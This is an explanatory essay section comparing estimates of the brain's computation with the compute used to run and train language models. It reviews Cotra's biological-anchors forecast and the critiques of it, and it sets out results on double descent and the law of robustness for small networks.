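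The cost of running a human-level AI depends heavily on which estimate of the brain's compute is used. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders assume that an H100, a leading AI chip in 2023, does about 10^15 useful FLOP/s and would cost $2.50 an hour at scale. Running an AI would then cost $2.50 an hour at Carlsmith's central estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s, and $250,000 to $2.5 million an hour at 10^20 to 10^21 FLOP/s.

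Even so, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders don't treat their brain estimate as a requirement. An AI could use efficient algorithms for arithmetic and image processing, and one that answers telephones wouldn't need a sense of smell or athletic reflexes. AI could also learn from words and records that people have distilled from raw experience. But early designs might be very inefficient. They therefore spread their probability for the computation required evenly over ten bands, from 10^16 FLOP/s or less to 10^25 or more, which puts half of the probability at or below their lower figure for the brain. They are more than 99% sure that if AI can do human work at human cost by 2043, it will be because it needs far less computation than they think the brain performs. But they give only a 10% chance that it needs 10^16 FLOP/s or less, a band that includes both Byrnes's bound and Cannell's estimate.

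## How does the computation of current AI systems compare with the brain's?

Current AI systems provide a check on these forecasts because some developers publish enough detail to calculate how much computation their systems do. The most capable general systems are language models, which process text as tokens, each a short word or part of a longer one. A language model generates text by repeatedly processing the text so far and adding one token.

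### The cost of a token

Like the strip detector, language models take about two FLOP for each weight. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, counts one multiplication and one addition per parameter for each token, so GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, takes about 3.5 × 10^11 FLOP per token.

Many newer models use only some of their parameters for each token, in a design called a mixture of experts. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) uses Mixtral 8x7B as an example. Each layer has eight alternative blocks of parameters (the experts), and a small component called a router picks two of them for each token. Only about 13 billion of the model's 47 billion parameters are active at a time, so it does about as much computation as an ordinary model with 13 billion parameters, although the computer has to hold all 47 billion in memory.

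Suppose a model has 50 billion active parameters and produces 100 tokens per second, far faster than anyone reads. At two FLOP per active parameter per token, it performs 10^13 FLOP/s. That is a hundredth of Carlsmith's central estimate for the brain, 10^15 FLOP/s, and equal to the bottom of his mechanistic range.

The rule leaves out attention, the step in which the model relates the current token to earlier ones. Attention usually took less than 10% of the computation in the models that the GPT-3 paper analysed, but it grows with the length of the text. *Inference economics of language models* (2025) gives this formula for each new token:

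attention FLOP = 4 × layers × heads per layer × numbers per head × tokens of text

GPT-3 has 96 layers, each with 96 attention heads that work on 128 numbers, so every token already in the text adds about 4.7 million FLOP to the computation for each new token. With 2,048 tokens, the most GPT-3 can take in, attention adds 3%. With 75,000 tokens, it would double the computation. Some current models accept a million tokens, and their developers have had to find kinds of attention that take less computation. The comparisons below leave attention out, so they are too low for very long texts.

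### Models of known size

Anthropic and OpenAI don't publish the sizes of their leading models, but developers of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, usually do. *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk’, a 1-trillion parameter text output model* (Franzen, 2026) reports that the French company's newest large model has 49 billion active parameters, almost exactly the number in the example. *Kimi K2* (2025) and *Kimi K3* describe two models from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

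| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | FLOP per token | FLOP/s at 100 tokens per second | Share of 10^15 FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 175 billion | 175 billion | 3.5 × 10^11 | 3.5 × 10^13 | 3.5% |
| Kimi K2 (2025) | 1 trillion | 32 billion | 6.4 × 10^10 | 6.4 × 10^12 | 0.6% |
| Mistral Large 4 (2026) | 1 trillion | 49 billion | 9.8 × 10^10 | 9.8 × 10^12 | 1% |
| Kimi K3 (2026) | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 2.1 × 10^11 | 2.1 × 10^13 | 2% |

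Kimi K3 uses 40% less computation per token than GPT-3, although it has 16 times as many parameters and is far more capable. Any figure for a closed model is a guess, but a closed model would need five trillion active parameters, 48 times as many as Kimi K3, to reach 10^15 FLOP/s at this speed.

These shares depend heavily on which brain estimate is right. Kimi K3 computes at twice the brain's rate if the brain's work takes 10^13 FLOP/s, but at about 1/5,000 of that rate if it takes 10^17 FLOP/s.

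### Comparing whole tasks

A machine that computes at a lower rate than the brain could still use more computation on a task if it took far longer to finish, so it is useful to compare totals. A model with 50 billion active parameters uses 10^11 FLOP per token, or 10^18 FLOP to process 10 million tokens. If the brain performs 10^15 FLOP/s, it uses about 3 × 10^19 FLOP in an eight-hour working day, roughly 30 times as much.

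Ten million tokens is a realistic amount for a programming task. Mistral published a chart of the average number of tokens several models used per task on a set of coding tests, and its scale runs to 20 million. Many of those tokens are probably files and earlier messages that the software resends to the model at every step. A server can store its calculations on that text instead of repeating them, so the actual computation may be well below two FLOP per active parameter for each token counted.

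The chart doesn't show how long a person would need for the same tasks. A brain at 10^15 FLOP/s takes 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes, to use 10^18 FLOP. If a person would need longer than that, the model does the task with less computation. With a brain estimate of 10^13 FLOP/s, the threshold is 28 hours, so the model would use more computation than a person on a day-long task. With an estimate of 10^17 FLOP/s, the threshold is ten seconds.

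### What models of this size can do

In Moonshot AI's July 2026 comparison, Kimi K3 came close to leading closed models on many tests. It scored 93.5% on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level physics, chemistry and biology, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 94.1%. On DeepSWE, a software engineering test, Kimi K3 scored 67.5% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 73.0%. The gap was larger on CritPt, a set of research-level physics problems, where Kimi K3 scored 23.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 32.3%. Moonshot AI ran some of the tests itself and often paired its model with its own coding software, which may have raised Kimi K3's scores.

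Models have more room for improvement on harder tests such as FrontierCode 2.0, which assesses the quality of a model's code, including whether a project's maintainers would accept it. Mistral reported in October 2026 that Mistral Large 4 scored 19.7% on this test and Kimi K3 scored 17.3%. In blind comparisons, graders preferred Mistral Large 4's code to Kimi K3's 64% of the time, but they preferred code from Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 to Mistral Large 4's 78% of the time. Some of the best performance in late 2026 therefore comes from models whose computation outsiders can't calculate.

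People also still do some whole jobs better than any of these models. In November 2026 the research group Epoch AI tested six models, including Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, on tasks from its own staff's work. None met the standard it expects of an employee, according to the summary in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. A month earlier, Epoch AI had concluded that AI could not yet automate AI research and development. To do these jobs, models might need more computation per token, but they might also improve enough through better training at the same size, which has produced much of the progress since GPT-3.

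The evidence from open-weight models is strongest for answering hard questions and writing software. For these tasks, about 2% of 10^15 FLOP/s is enough to perform at a level few people could match in the same time. That may not be enough for everything a skilled employee does.

### Long reasoning and teams of agents

Kimi K3 always writes out a chain of reasoning before it answers. If it uses 100,000 tokens on a question, it performs 2 × 10^16 FLOP, about 600 times the 3.5 × 10^13 FLOP that GPT-3 would have used for a direct answer of 100 tokens. Newer models therefore owe some of their ability to doing much more computation per answer, which comparisons of computation per token leave out.

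If the brain computes at 10^15 FLOP/s, it uses about 2 × 10^16 FLOP in 21 seconds. Kimi K3 would take almost 17 minutes to do the same amount of computation, generating 100,000 tokens at 100 per second. Long reasoning increases the total computation, but the rate stays at about 2% of the brain's.

Running many copies at once does increase the rate. Forty-eight copies of Kimi K3 would together reach 10^15 FLOP/s. A thousand copies running for 24 hours would use 1.8 × 10^21 FLOP, as much as a brain at 10^15 FLOP/s uses in 62 eight-hour days. If such a team solved a problem that would have taken one person a year, it would have used less computation than the person's brain. If the person could have solved it in a week, the team would have used about twelve times as much. A result by a large team of agents is therefore evidence that AI needs less computation than a brain only if the whole team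 used less.

### What else does the brain's figure include?

The brain estimate covers everything a brain does, including balance, movement and other control of the body. Kimi K3 handles text, images and video but doesn't control a body. If only a tenth of the brain's computation contributes to a desk job, the fair comparison is with 10^14 FLOP/s, and Kimi K3's share rises from 2% to 21%. If the fraction is a hundredth, Kimi K3 computes at twice the rate of the brain's relevant computation.

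Nobody knows the fraction, for the same reasons that make the functional method so uncertain. But a machine that does desk work doesn't need a sense of balance, so the objection matters less for predicting how much computation the machine needs than for claims that its method is more efficient than the brain's.

Comparisons of parameters with synapses have a similar problem. The brain has about 36 to 360 times as many synapses as Kimi K3 has parameters. Each stores a similar amount of information, about four bits for most of Kimi K3's parameters and at least 4.7 bits for a synapse. But at 100 tokens per second, Kimi K3 uses its average parameter almost four times a second, while a synapse carries a spike once every one to ten seconds.

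Kimi K3 therefore uses its parameters about 10^13 times per second in total, while spikes cross the brain's synapses 10^13 to 10^15 times per second. The brain's rate is thus 1 to 100 times Kimi K3's, a smaller gap than the raw counts suggest. The two events aren't equivalent, however, because a synapse may do more than multiply and add, and it keeps changing as a person learns.

Kimi K3 needs much more hardware for its memory than for its arithmetic. At four bits per parameter, it takes up about 1.4 terabytes. The RTX 4090 gaming card in Byrnes's forecast could do the arithmetic for 100 tokens per second at a quarter of its rated speed, but it would take 58 such cards to hold the model. Reading 104 billion parameters for every token at that rate would also take the memory bandwidth of about five cards. *Inference economics of language models* assumes that the time per token depends on whichever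 takes longer, reading the data or doing the arithmetic. A data centre reduces the bandwidth needed per user by handling many users' requests together and reading each parameter once for all of them.

FLOP/s has thus become a poor guide to how many AI agents a given stock of chips can run. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its computing capacity grew only 2.6-fold. In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, Li and Bye (2026) estimated how many agents the chips produced over two years could support. They started from projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory, because its supply limits AI chip production, and arrived at tens to hundreds of millions of agents on the most capable models, or billions on cheaper ones.

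### The falling cost of a given ability

The amount of computation needed for a task also changes over time, and the best recent data on this are prices. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) found that the lowest price of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games such as chess has fallen by about 47% per quarter, or 13-fold per year. In January 2025, it cost about 30 cents per question to score 75% on GPQA Diamond with an OpenAI reasoning model. Less than 18 months later, another OpenAI model reached the same score for 0.04 cents per question, about 725 times less.

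Other estimates vary widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites one of 10-fold to 1,000-fold a year, depending on the level of performance, and another of 24.5-fold on one mathematics benchmark but about threefold on a second.

Prices can fall even if the computation doesn't. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies charge a premium when a level of performance is new and lose it as competitors catch up. This could explain why the price of achieving a given score falls 75-fold a year at first but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. Nils H. Lehr, a reader of their article, objected that investors are covering AI companies' losses, so subsidies may explain some of the decline.

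Chips are getting cheaper too. Roodman and Bye describe the 13-fold annual decline as six times faster than the decline in the price of computation. If they are comparing exponential rates, the price of computation falls about 1.5-fold a year. Dividing 13 by 1.5 leaves a factor of between 8 and 9 for everything else, including smaller models, shorter reasoning, better use of chips and lower profits. The reduction in FLOP alone is probably smaller.

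Some evidence measures the computation more directly. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* reports that Mixtral matched the quality of Llama 2 70B with 13 billion active parameters instead of 70 billion, and so with less than a fifth of the computation per token. Mistral trained its Large 4 model for three more weeks after the preview, which raised the model's score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of tasks carried out by typing commands, from 28% to 41% and reduced the number of tokens it produced by 30%.

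A threshold such as "human-level AI needs 10^15 FLOP/s" therefore needs to specify a date. If the computation needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, a job that takes 10^15 FLOP/s today will take about 4 × 10^13 FLOP/s in three years. *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model of how AI might affect the economy, accounts for this by counting "effective" FLOP, a measure that rises with better algorithms as well as with more hardware. The paper acknowledges that this reduces algorithmic progress to a single number, even though some improvements may help large systems more than small ones.

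The same trend makes early failures weak evidence about what is possible. If no system running at 10^15 FLOP/s can do a job this year, a better-trained one of the same size may do it next year. The decline must stop somewhere, but we can't tell where from prices. A cheap model may also cope less well with unfamiliar problems than a more expensive one with the same benchmark score.

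## How have training forecasts based on the brain fared?

The best-known forecast of the cost of training an AI system, as opposed to running a finished one, also starts from the brain. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, wrote a draft report on when someone could afford to train "transformative" AI. In a summary on the blog Cold Takes, the term means AI that can automate essentially all the human activities needed to speed up science and technology, which is a much higher standard than passing exams or writing software.

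Cotra wanted to know how much computation the training would take with 2020 methods, and when it would become affordable. Nobody could measure the amount directly, so she made six estimates from biology, which she called anchors. She averaged them, giving more weight to those she found more plausible, and assigned a 10% probability to all six being much too low.

### The anchors

The lifetime anchor treats growing up as the brain's training run. Epoch AI describes it as the computation a brain performs from birth to age 32, which is about 10^9 seconds. At Carlsmith's central estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s, the total is:

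10^15 FLOP/s × 10^9 seconds = 10^24 FLOP

GPT-3 had already used about 10^23 operations. Cotra doubted that a machine could learn with so little computation, and her median for this anchor was about 10^28, ten thousand times the simple product. She gave the anchor only 5% of the weight, according to CeSIA, a French AI safety centre. A reader quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422* pointed to one assumption behind her doubt, that artificial systems would be about 300 times (2.5 powers of ten) less efficient.

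A child doesn't start from nothing, though, because evolution has already shaped the newborn brain. The evolution anchor therefore counts the computation of every animal since the first neurons. Nearly all of it comes from nematodes, tiny worms so numerous that Cotra could ignore everything larger. Hundreds of millions of years is about 10^16 seconds, and she put the nervous systems alive at any moment at 10^25 FLOP/s:

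10^25 FLOP/s × 10^16 seconds = 10^41 FLOP

Some accounts give 10^45 FLOP, which would require the world's animals to have computed at 10^29 FLOP/s. Repeating evolution in a computer could take more than 10^41 FLOP, because that figure leaves out simulating the animals' environment.

Most of the weight went to anchors between these extremes. The three neural network anchors imagine training an artificial network of about the brain's size by gradient descent. The computation is then:

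training FLOP = FLOP per second of experience × seconds per example × number of examples

A larger network needs more examples, roughly in proportion to its parameters, so doubling its size about quadruples the training computation. The length of each example matters just as much. Cotra called this the effective horizon length, meaning how much experience it takes to tell whether a small change to the network made it better or worse. The effect is clear immediately when a network predicts the next word, but might take months to show when it runs a business.

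Suppose the machine needs 10^16 FLOP/s, ten times the central brain estimate, and ten trillion examples. If each example lasts one second, training takes 10^29 FLOP. CeSIA gives Cotra's figures as about 10^32 for short horizons, 10^34 for medium ones and 10^37 for long ones. With the same round numbers, these correspond to examples lasting 17 minutes, 28 hours and three years. (The remaining anchor works in a similar way but takes the number of parameters from the size of the human genome.)

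### From computation to dates

To convert the FLOP needed for training into a forecast year, Cotra projected how much developers would spend, how fast computation would get cheaper, and how fast better algorithms would reduce the amount of computation needed. Her model, like Epoch AI's later GATE model, combined all three into one measure, effective compute.

According to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* (2022), Ajeya Cotra's model gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. These are the dates by which someone could afford to train such a system, and building it might take longer.

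In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) moved her dates earlier, giving transformative AI a 15% chance by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050, with even odds by about 2040. She had lowered the bar for what counts as transformative, come to think that training on short examples might be enough, and seen faster progress than she expected. More recently she has put even odds on 2031 or 2032, but for a substantially weaker milestone than the one in her 2020 report. Under the 2020 model, the chance of reaching the original milestone by then was about 10%.

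### Does a brain's computation tell us anything about an AI's?

In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2021) argues that better numbers could not fix the method. He points out that the brain runs on about 20 watts, yet nobody would predict that human-level AI will arrive once computers can draw 20 watts, because neurons and chips obviously use energy in different ways. He argues that they also use computation in different ways, and that comparing how much they compute seems reasonable only because we know so little about how either uses it.

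In his view, the computation an AI needs depends on how much its builders know. Biology provides one data point, for evolution's methods, and doesn't show how the requirement falls as people learn more. Since knowledge mostly accumulates, he expected such estimates to be too high, rather than equally likely to be too high or too low.

Cotra assumed that growing knowledge would halve the computation needed every two to three years. Yudkowsky applied that rate to the past. Methods would have become about 50 times more efficient between 2006 and 2021, so a team with 2006 methods and 50 times the computation should have been able to match anything AI did in 2021. It should also have been able to play professional-level Go with 8 to 16 times the computation of AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best players. Yudkowsky found this absurd, because in 2006 researchers were only starting to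 work out how to train networks of more than a few layers.

One of Cotra's colleagues at Open Philanthropy replied that most of this attacked a claim she hadn't made. Her report estimates when it will become affordable to build transformative AI by scaling up the networks of 2020, but doesn't assume that people will build it that way. By then, somebody will probably have taken that route or found a cheaper one. On this reading, the anchors give a soft upper limit on how long transformative AI will take to arrive. Cotra had said this too, although she thought other obstacles, such as a shortage of suitable data, might cancel out the difference.

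Yudkowsky replied that a way of building human-level AI sets a limit only if it would work. He suspected, wrongly, that scaled-up versions of GPT-3 would be only slightly better than the original. Developers have continued to get better models from larger training runs. To illustrate how a new technique might undercut Cotra's estimates, he chose the mixture of experts. He said he didn't expect it to succeed, but Kimi K3 now uses it. However, a mixture of experts is still a neural network trained by gradient descent, and its benefit can be expressed as FLOP saved, which is how Cotra's model treats progress.

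The 20-watt analogy is also less damaging than it first looks. Networks improve fairly predictably with training computation, so computation is a sensible unit for comparing them. Using it to compare networks with brains is harder to justify. Cotra checked this step by comparing existing models with animals. If her requirements were ten billion times too low, the models of 2020 should have been nowhere near the abilities of a fruit fly, and if they were ten billion times too high, the models should have matched primates. Neither was the case, which is some reassurance, but smaller errors could still span the gap between one anchor and the next several times over.

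### The case for a single lifetime

Steven Byrnes, who thought one gaming graphics card could probably run a human-level AI, takes the lifetime anchor much more seriously than Cotra did. He argues that if researchers worked out the brain's learning rules and wrote them as a program, the program would only have to learn what a person learns, and researchers wouldn't need to repeat evolution's search for the rules.

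The brain itself fits poorly with the neural network anchors. It has at least 10^14 synapses, so by the rule that training data grows with network size, it should need something like ten trillion examples, but a 32-year-old has lived for only about a billion seconds. Either the brain learns from far less data than artificial networks do, or evolution supplied much of the result in advance. The genome's small size supports Byrnes's view, but the genome might still hold enough information to make learning much easier.

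At Byrnes's upper limit of 10^14 FLOP/s, the brain would perform 10^23 FLOP over a lifetime, about what GPT-3's training used. GPT-3 was nowhere near human-level, so on his account it lacked the right algorithm rather than sufficient computation. This makes his version of the anchor hard to refute, because however much computation developers use without success, he can reply that they still have the wrong algorithm.

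### Why the dates came out late

In February 2026 Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, reviewed Cotra's forecast in a post titled *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*. He thinks she got the hard parts right, including the huge growth in spending on data centres, but he no longer finds a median date in the 2050s plausible. Using figures John Crox compiled from Epoch AI's data, he found that she expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, while it grew 10.7-fold. Over five years, that difference compounds to a factor of more than 200.

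About three-quarters of the gap, counted in powers of ten, comes from algorithms. Cotra expected them to become 30% more efficient each year, but the measured improvement was 200%, meaning efficiency tripled each year. She had warned that she had "done very little research into algorithmic progress trends". Her main source was a study of image classifiers, which found that the training computation needed to match AlexNet, a network from 2012, fell 44-fold in seven years, halving every 16 months. She lengthened the halving time to two or three years because researchers can optimise for a narrow test more easily than for general ability. Even halving every 16 months, which improves efficiency about 1.7-fold a year, would have been too slow. Alexander's explanation is that matching AlexNet had become an easy task with few easy improvements left, while harder tasks had many.

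The predicted date depends more on the growth rate than on the choice of anchor. Going from GPT-3's 10^23 FLOP to the medium-horizon anchor's 10^34 takes 20 years at 3.6-fold annual growth and under 11 years at 10.7-fold. At the faster rate, an anchor a hundred times larger delays the date by only about two years. When Crox put the newer figures into Tom Davidson's 2023 revision of Cotra's model, the predicted date moved from 2043 to 2030. So the late dates are only weak evidence against the anchors.

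A commenter on Astral Codex Ten objected to this account, suspecting that social pressure had pushed Open Philanthropy's forecasts towards respectable-sounding dates. The commenter admitted that this is hard to test. Such pressure could have affected the model's results, since someone who reset its parameters to his own guesses at the time got a median of about 2030.

Newer forecasts still use effective compute but no longer rely on biology. The AI Futures Project estimates how much effective compute is needed for an AI that could replace a company's programmers. It bases this estimate on the length of coding tasks that existing systems can complete and how that length has grown.

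### What recent models took to train

Most developers keep their training computation secret, so the best recent evidence comes from Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, writes that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the state of the art, took under 10^26 FLOP to train. He also writes that recent gains have come mainly from algorithmic progress, and that outside estimates of Claude's training computation have typically been too high.

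The figure covers reinforcement learning as well as the initial training on text, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. Vladimir Nesov replied that the figure applies only to "most" models, so the largest, such as Claude Fable, may have used more. He guesses 3 × 10^26 for an earlier version of Fable. Other developers may also need more for the same result. Anthropic's Sam McCandlish believes that the company trains more efficiently than its competitors, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report.

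Cotra's figures assume the methods of 2020, so a fair comparison has to credit the 2026 models with six years of better algorithms. At threefold a year, that is a factor of about 700, which makes 10^26 FLOP worth about 7 × 10^28 in 2020 terms:

| Anchor | FLOP | Compared with 10^26 | Compared with 7 × 10^28 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime, simple product | 10^24 | 100 times smaller | does not apply |
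| Lifetime, Cotra's median | 10^28 | 100 times larger | 7 times smaller |
| Short horizon | 10^32 | a million times larger | 1,400 times larger |
| Medium horizon | 10^34 | 100 million times larger | 140,000 times larger |
| Long horizon | 10^37 | 10^11 times larger | 140 million times larger |
| Evolution | 10^41 | 10^15 times larger | 10^12 times larger |

The last column depends heavily on the threefold yearly rate of algorithmic improvement. If algorithms had improved tenfold a year, 10^26 FLOP in 2026 would be equivalent to 10^32 FLOP with 2020 algorithms, which is the short-horizon figure. By Epoch AI's numbers, algorithms account for a little under half of the growth in effective compute from 2020 to 2025, while *My picture of the present in AI* puts their share of overall progress at perhaps 60 to 80%. If outsiders' overestimates of training computation grew over time, outsiders have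 credited hardware with gains that came from algorithms.

Progress may also have sped up. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen, before any reinforcement learning. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed figures that OpenAI published for 13 of its models and found that this loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. The test text came from OpenAI's own code, and larger training runs, as well as better methods, could have contributed to the faster fall. Pretraining loss also doesn't capture gains from reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss, but Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, reports that they scored 127 and 149 on a measure of capability, largely because o3 had more reinforcement learning.

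The conversion between 2020 and 2026 FLOP may also depend on the size of the training run. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with invented numbers in which a mixture of experts makes training only 10% more efficient at 10^20 FLOP but four times as efficient at 10^25. This somewhat supports Yudkowsky's complaint about 2006, since a method without such improvements falls further behind as training runs grow.

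### Which anchors can the record test?

If "human-level" means answering expert questions and writing software at a professional standard, the neural network anchors were too high. Models have reached that level with at most a thousandth of the training compute in the short-horizon forecast, even after the adjustment for better algorithms. These models are also smaller than a brain, contrary to the assumption behind the anchors. In its summary of Cotra's work, Cold Takes expected roughly brain-sized models within about a decade, but Kimi K3 is still far smaller.

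By this standard, the lifetime anchor comes closest. Cotra's median of 10^28 is within a factor of ten of the adjusted figure, and the simple product of 10^24 is within a factor of 100 of what Anthropic used. But the agreement doesn't show that machines learn as people do, because language models reach a similar total by training on far more text than a person reads.

The record is much less informative if "human-level" means transformative AI in Cotra's sense. No released system can yet do all the work of a researcher. The models of 2026 used up to 100 times the simple lifetime product of 10^24 FLOP, so that amount is not enough with today's methods. The larger anchors remain untested for this standard because nobody has trained a model with 10^32 FLOP or more. Success at 10^27 FLOP would show that they were too high, but a few more years without success would not show that they were right.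 The evolution anchor is the hardest to test because it is a rough upper limit, which is compatible with success at any lower figure.

Models learned to do hour-long programming jobs after training that consisted largely of predicting the next word, with feedback at every step. This is some evidence against the longer-horizon anchors, at least for programming. Alexander argues that an AI needs a planning horizon of more than seconds, because models could already do most tasks that take people seconds and were still not human-level, but this confuses the length of a task with the length of a training example. Reinforcement learning now gives models feedback on whole tasks, which can take hours, and feedback on work such as running a research programme might take months. The longer horizons could still matter if models can't learn that kind of work from shorter examples.

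## Is there a mathematical reason for small networks to be less robust?

Skeptics suspect that small networks match people only on familiar kinds of input. Since 2020, theorists have proved results that partly support this suspicion, although statisticians had long taught that larger models were less trustworthy.

### The classical case for small models

Suppose a few photographs in a training set have the wrong label. A network with few parameters can't learn each mistake separately, so it has to rely on patterns that many photographs share. A larger network can memorise the mistakes, which may cause errors on similar new photographs. Statisticians call this overfitting. They usually advised choosing a model large enough to capture the real pattern but too small to memorise the noise. They expected the error on new data to fall, reach a minimum and rise again as models grew.

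In *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018) trained simple networks of many sizes on 10,000 images of handwritten digits. As the networks grew, their error on new digits fell and then rose, as expected. It peaked at 10,000 parameters, just enough to fit every training image exactly, and a network of that size was useless on new digits. With still more parameters, the error fell again, to below its earlier minimum. This pattern is known as double descent.

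Their explanation is that a network at the peak has essentially one way to fit all the examples, even if that fit is contorted. A larger network has many ways to fit them, and their training method produced the fit with the smallest weights, which is usually smoother. In a demonstration with ten data points, the overall size of the weights fell from 695 with 40 units to 159 with 4,000, and the fitted curve looked smoother.

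*Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) traces double descent back to three decades before Belkin and colleagues' work and shows that it also occurs in linear models. Double descent doesn't strictly conflict with the classical theory, according to *Classical Statistical (In-Sample) Intuitions Don't Generalize Well* (2024), because that theory mostly considered new labels for the same inputs, while double descent appears only with new inputs. Noisy labels make the second descent more pronounced, according to research reviewed in *Deep Exploration of Epoch-wise Double Descent in Noisy Data* (2026). *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) reports that double descent generally doesn't appear when researchers scale up language models. This may be because stopping training early can remove it.

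These findings weaken the classical reason for preferring small networks. They don't show that small networks are less robust, because the experiments tested networks on new data of the same kind as the training data.

### The law of robustness

Theorists often study robustness through a network's Lipschitz constant, which is the most its output can change per unit change of input. If the constant is low, no small change to an input can alter the output much. The adversarial change to the strip detector altered three pixels by 0.3 each, which moved the input a distance of 0.52 (the square root of 3 × 0.3²). The output fell by 1.6, so the detector's Lipschitz constant must be at least 3.1, and it is in fact 7.1.

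In *A law of robustness for two-layers neural networks*, Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj (2020) conjectured that small networks can't fit random labels smoothly. Suppose a network with one layer of k intermediate units fits n random inputs of d numbers each, labelled +1 or −1 at random. They conjectured that its Lipschitz constant, which is its maximum steepness, must be at least about √(n/k). About n/d units are enough to memorise the labels, but the constant would then be at least about √d. A smooth fit would take about n units, one for each example. When they trained networks with n units, the steepness stayed roughly the same as d grew. With 10n/d units, it grew roughly in proportion to √d.

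A year later, Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved a version that covers deep networks and many other kinds of model:

Lipschitz constant ≥ (ε/σ) × √(nd/p), up to constant and logarithmic factors

- n is the number of training examples.
- d is the number of numbers in each input.
- p is the number of parameters.
- σ² is the noise level, the average squared error that would remain even if someone knew the best possible prediction for every input.
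- ε is how far the network's average squared error on the training data is below σ².

The theorem holds with high probability if the labels contain some noise, the parameters aren't astronomically large, and the inputs satisfy a condition called isoperimetry. For fixed ε and σ, keeping the Lipschitz constant near 1 takes about nd parameters, d times as many as are needed just to fit the data.

### Fitting 100 random labels

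Suppose a data set has 100 random inputs, each made of 400 numbers and lying at distance 1 from the origin, with a random label of +1 or −1. Fitting the labels means solving 100 equations, and 100 adjustable numbers are generally enough to do that.

A linear network that multiplies each of the 400 numbers by a weight and adds the results has more parameters than it needs to fit the data exactly. Its smoothest exact fit has a Lipschitz constant of about 11.5, so moving an input by 0.09 in the worst direction lowers an output of 1 to 0, the dividing line between the labels. That move, spread across the 400 numbers, changes each one by less than a tenth of its typical size.

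A smoother network can store all the inputs and build a bump around each one. The bump equals the label at the stored input and slopes to 0 at a distance of 0.5. Random inputs this long are almost certain to be more than 1 apart, so the bumps don't overlap and the Lipschitz constant is 2. But the network has to store 400 numbers and a label for every input, a total of 40,100 parameters. It would need fewer if it stored only the first 40 numbers of each input, but the inputs are closer together when compared on those numbers alone, so the bumps would have to be steeper.

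| Network | Parameters | Lipschitz constant | √(nd/p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 400 | about 11.5 | 10 |
| Bumps using 40 numbers per input | 4,100 | about 7 | 3.1 |
| Bumps using all 400 numbers | 40,100 | 2 | 1 |

The last column leaves out the theorem's constant and logarithmic factors, so only its trend is meaningful. Bubeck and Sellke use similar bumps to show that their bound is close to the best possible.

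### Why the law holds

The proof uses the fact that in a space with many dimensions, a smooth function has nearly the same value almost everywhere. In the example, the first number of an input could be anything from −1 to 1, but it is almost always between −0.15 and 0.15. Isoperimetry means that every smooth function of the data behaves this way. If a function has Lipschitz constant L, its value at a random input differs from its average by t or more with probability at most 2e^(−dt²/(2cL²)), where c depends on how the data is distributed.

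Now suppose we choose one function before seeing any data. To fit random labels, it must equal 1 at about half the inputs and −1 at the rest. Whatever the function's average is, at least one of those two values differs from it by at least 1. Ignoring constants, the function takes that value at a random input with probability at most e^(−d/L²), so it fits all n labels with probability at most about e^(−nd/L²). With 100 inputs, 400 dimensions and L = 2, this bound is e^(−10,000).

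Training can choose among many functions, but a network with p parameters of limited size can produce only about e^p noticeably different ones, again ignoring logarithmic factors. The probability that any of them fits is at most e^p × e^(−nd/L²). This is tiny unless p is at least about nd/L², or equivalently, L is at least about √(nd/p). For the linear network with 400 weights, the probability of a fit with L = 2 would be around e^(−9,600).

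This argument applies however engineers train the network. They can't avoid the bound by distillation, for instance, which trains a small network to imitate a large one. Bubeck and Sellke show that this gains at most a logarithmic factor in the size of the large network. A pruned network, made by removing parameters from a trained one, can be smoother than its raw parameter count suggests. In *No Free Prune*, Kumar, Luo and Sellke (2024) prove a version of the law in which the effective number of parameters also includes information about the training data contained in the choice of which parameters to keep.

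### Relaxing the conditions

Without a limit on the size of parameters, a single parameter with enough digits could fit anything by serving as an index into a list of all smooth functions. Bubeck and Sellke constructed a three-layer network that gets around the law of robustness in this way.

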